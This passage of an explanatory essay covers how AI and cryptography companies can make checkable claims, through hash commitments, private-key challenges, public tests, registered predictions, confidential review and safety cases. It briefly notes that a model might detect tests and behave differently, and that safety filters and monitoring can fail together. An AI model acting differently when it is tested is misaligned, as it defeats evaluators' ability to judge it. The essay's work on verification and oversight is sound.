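3. It runs the text and the number through the hash function and publishes only the fingerprint, somewhere that records the date and that the company can't edit.
4. Once the details are safe to release, it publishes the text and the random number.
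5. Anyone can run both through the same function and see whether the fingerprint matches.

The random number prevents guessing. If the company had hashed only the sentence "P-256 is broken", an outsider could have hashed that sentence with the name of each well-known algorithm and found the match within a second. A 256-bit random number creates too many possibilities to try.

A matching fingerprint proves that the text existed when the company published the fingerprint and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is true or complete. A company could publish the fingerprint of a mistaken or fabricated finding and reveal the unchanged text a year later, or it could leave its worst result out of the text.

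A company could also cheat by sealing ten contradictory forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. Readers should therefore ask for a public list of all the company's commitments, with a deadline for opening each one. A commitment that stays sealed past its deadline would be a reason for suspicion, though the company might have an innocent explanation, such as a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

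The joint statement of 5 December contains no such fingerprint. With one, and a named date for revealing the text, neither company could later rewrite its account unnoticed. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. A fingerprint published on the day of discovery would eventually show how long they had waited. However, a company that wanted to look prompt could delay the fingerprint too, so it would prove only that the company knew of the weaknesses by that date.

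Commitments would suit ordinary software flaws even better, because their details usually become much less dangerous once people have installed a fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos, critics who saw the warning as marketing complained that they could check very little. Publishing a fingerprint of each undisclosed flaw lets readers confirm later that the company had found it, and count how many of its claims held up.

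Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes research on proofs that would let a provider commit to a particular AI model and then show that this model produced a given answer. Users can't now tell whether someone has substituted a cheaper model. If the method becomes practical, an evaluator could test the committed model, and customers could check that they were using the same one. This would answer one of Ana's worries about safety tests, that the company tests one version and sells another, but it would not tell her whether the tested version was safe.

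### Proving that an attack works without explaining it

A company that has found an attack on encryption can prove more than a commitment would. Elliptic-curve encryption uses a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which its owner keeps secret. A sceptic could create a new pair of keys, give the company only the public one, and ask for the private one. If the company returned it, the sceptic would know that the attack worked but would learn almost nothing about how.

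The demonstration would have to be private, because a public one would reveal which type of encryption to attack. It might also be very expensive. Valsorda thinks "no immediate and widespread threat" could mean that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could pay to run it. In that case the company could break a smaller key and explain to the sceptic how the cost rises with key size, though the sceptic would still have to take some of the explanation on trust.

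The choice of sceptic matters more than the mathematics. If Bernstein set the challenge and reported that the company had passed, few people could accuse him of covering for the NSA. Soghoian likewise wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. Experts who now know the details can do little to reassure anyone if they have promised to say nothing.

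### How much trust other evidence requires

For most questions about AI safety, a sceptic can't ask for proof as conclusive as a private key. The table ranks five other kinds of evidence, starting with the one that requires the least trust in the company.

| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every logical step | That the formal statement means what the company says it means |
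| Public test | The score, by running the test again | That the test measures something important and the company didn't train the model on it |
| Prediction registered before release | Whether it came true | That someone counted the failures honestly |
| Confidential review by a rival or critic | The reviewer's identity and conclusion | The reviewer, and that the company showed them everything relevant |
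| Safety case | Whether the argument makes sense | Most of the evidence behind it |

In a machine-checked proof, a computer program such as Lean verifies each step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the mathematician or the AI that wrote it. A developer could use one to show that the software guarding its models never grants access without two people's approval. The developer could not prove that a chatbot will never help a terrorist, because nobody knows how to express that in mathematics. Even for the access software, someone has to read the formal statement and confirm that it covers cases such as an administrator resetting both passwords.

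Public tests provide less certainty but can check more kinds of claims. A developer can publish its questions, its scoring rules and the exact version of the model, and let others rerun the test. It should also report how many times it ran each question, because chatbots' answers vary between attempts. A developer can undermine a public test by training its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A university could check for this by writing new questions of the same type and comparing the scores. Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to share, because good questions about making a virus would help someone who wanted to make one.

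A company can also say in advance what it expects to happen. Suppose it registers a prediction that ten outside experts, with 100 hours each, will fail to get past a new model's biological filters. Ana thinks such predictions come true for 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones, and considers this company equally likely to be either. Her belief that the company is careful should rise from 50% to 75% if the experts fail, and drop to 12.5% if they succeed. A vaguer forecast, such as "we expect no major problems", might come true for 90% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones, so seeing it come true would raise her belief only to 51%.

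Predictions about what happens after release are more important and harder to score. If a company forecasts fewer than five serious incidents in six months, someone has to define "serious" beforehand and look for incidents that the company missed. Otherwise the company could make its forecast appear correct by not looking hard for incidents.

Confidential review is for evidence the company can't publish at all. The reviewer should be someone motivated to find problems, such as a competitor's security team or a well-known critic, because a favorable review from them is more surprising than one from a friend. As with embedded evaluators, the agreement should let the reviewer say what the company withheld.

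A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long written them. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For an AI model, the main claim might be that customers can't use it to cause a major cyberattack. The smaller claims might be that the model's filters block most such requests and that the company's monitoring catches the rest in time.

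Writing out the safety argument lets a critic find the weak step. Suppose filters and monitoring each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, 1% of attempts succeed, but up to 10% could succeed if the attempts that get past the filters also get past the monitoring. An ordinary safety report might say only that the company has "multiple layers of protection", which would be true in either case.

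A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company's staff may likewise start by assuming their model is ready to sell. A safety case is therefore most useful if the company publishes as much of it as it can and pays someone to look for flaws in it.

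The evidence that requires the least trust also covers the narrowest questions. Most people want to know whether an AI system is safe, and only a safety case is meant to address that directly. A developer can ask for less trust by supporting each part of the case with the strongest evidence available: a proof for the access software, public tests for common types of misuse, and a hostile reviewer for whatever it has to keep secret.

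### What checking can't settle

No number of successful tests can prove that a model is harmless. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests could still misbehave 0.3% of the time, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar requests a day would fail 3,000 times. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. They would also have to assume that real users behave like the testers and that the model can't detect tests.

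A test that finds a danger is much more conclusive than one that finds none, because a single confirmed break-in shows that a model can break in. Developers can therefore prove their warnings more easily than their assurances. This gives some reassurance to people who suspect hype, since they can ask for a demonstration, but it doesn't help people who suspect concealment.

Some evidence is dangerous to publish, and a company can use this as an excuse. Outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a page because the page would help criminals or because it was embarrassing. Setting a release date helps, as does letting a critic confirm the reason. For a software flaw, the date might be 90 days after a fix, but for an encryption weakness it may be many years, since anyone who stored old messages could still use the weakness to read them.

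Very few people can check any of this themselves. Most users of P-256 have never heard of it, and they couldn't run Valsorda's program or judge whether he had written it correctly. They still have to trust somebody, but when a company publishes its evidence, it doesn't have to be anyone in particular, because any capable person who found a mistake could announce it. Suppose each person who can check has a 50% chance of being honest and willing to speak. If ten people with no ties to one another all notice a mistake, the public has a 99.9% chance of hearing about it, compared with 50% if only one person can check. Thousands of programmers can rerun the generator that produced the seeds, but the few experts who know about December's discovery have reportedly promised not to discuss it.
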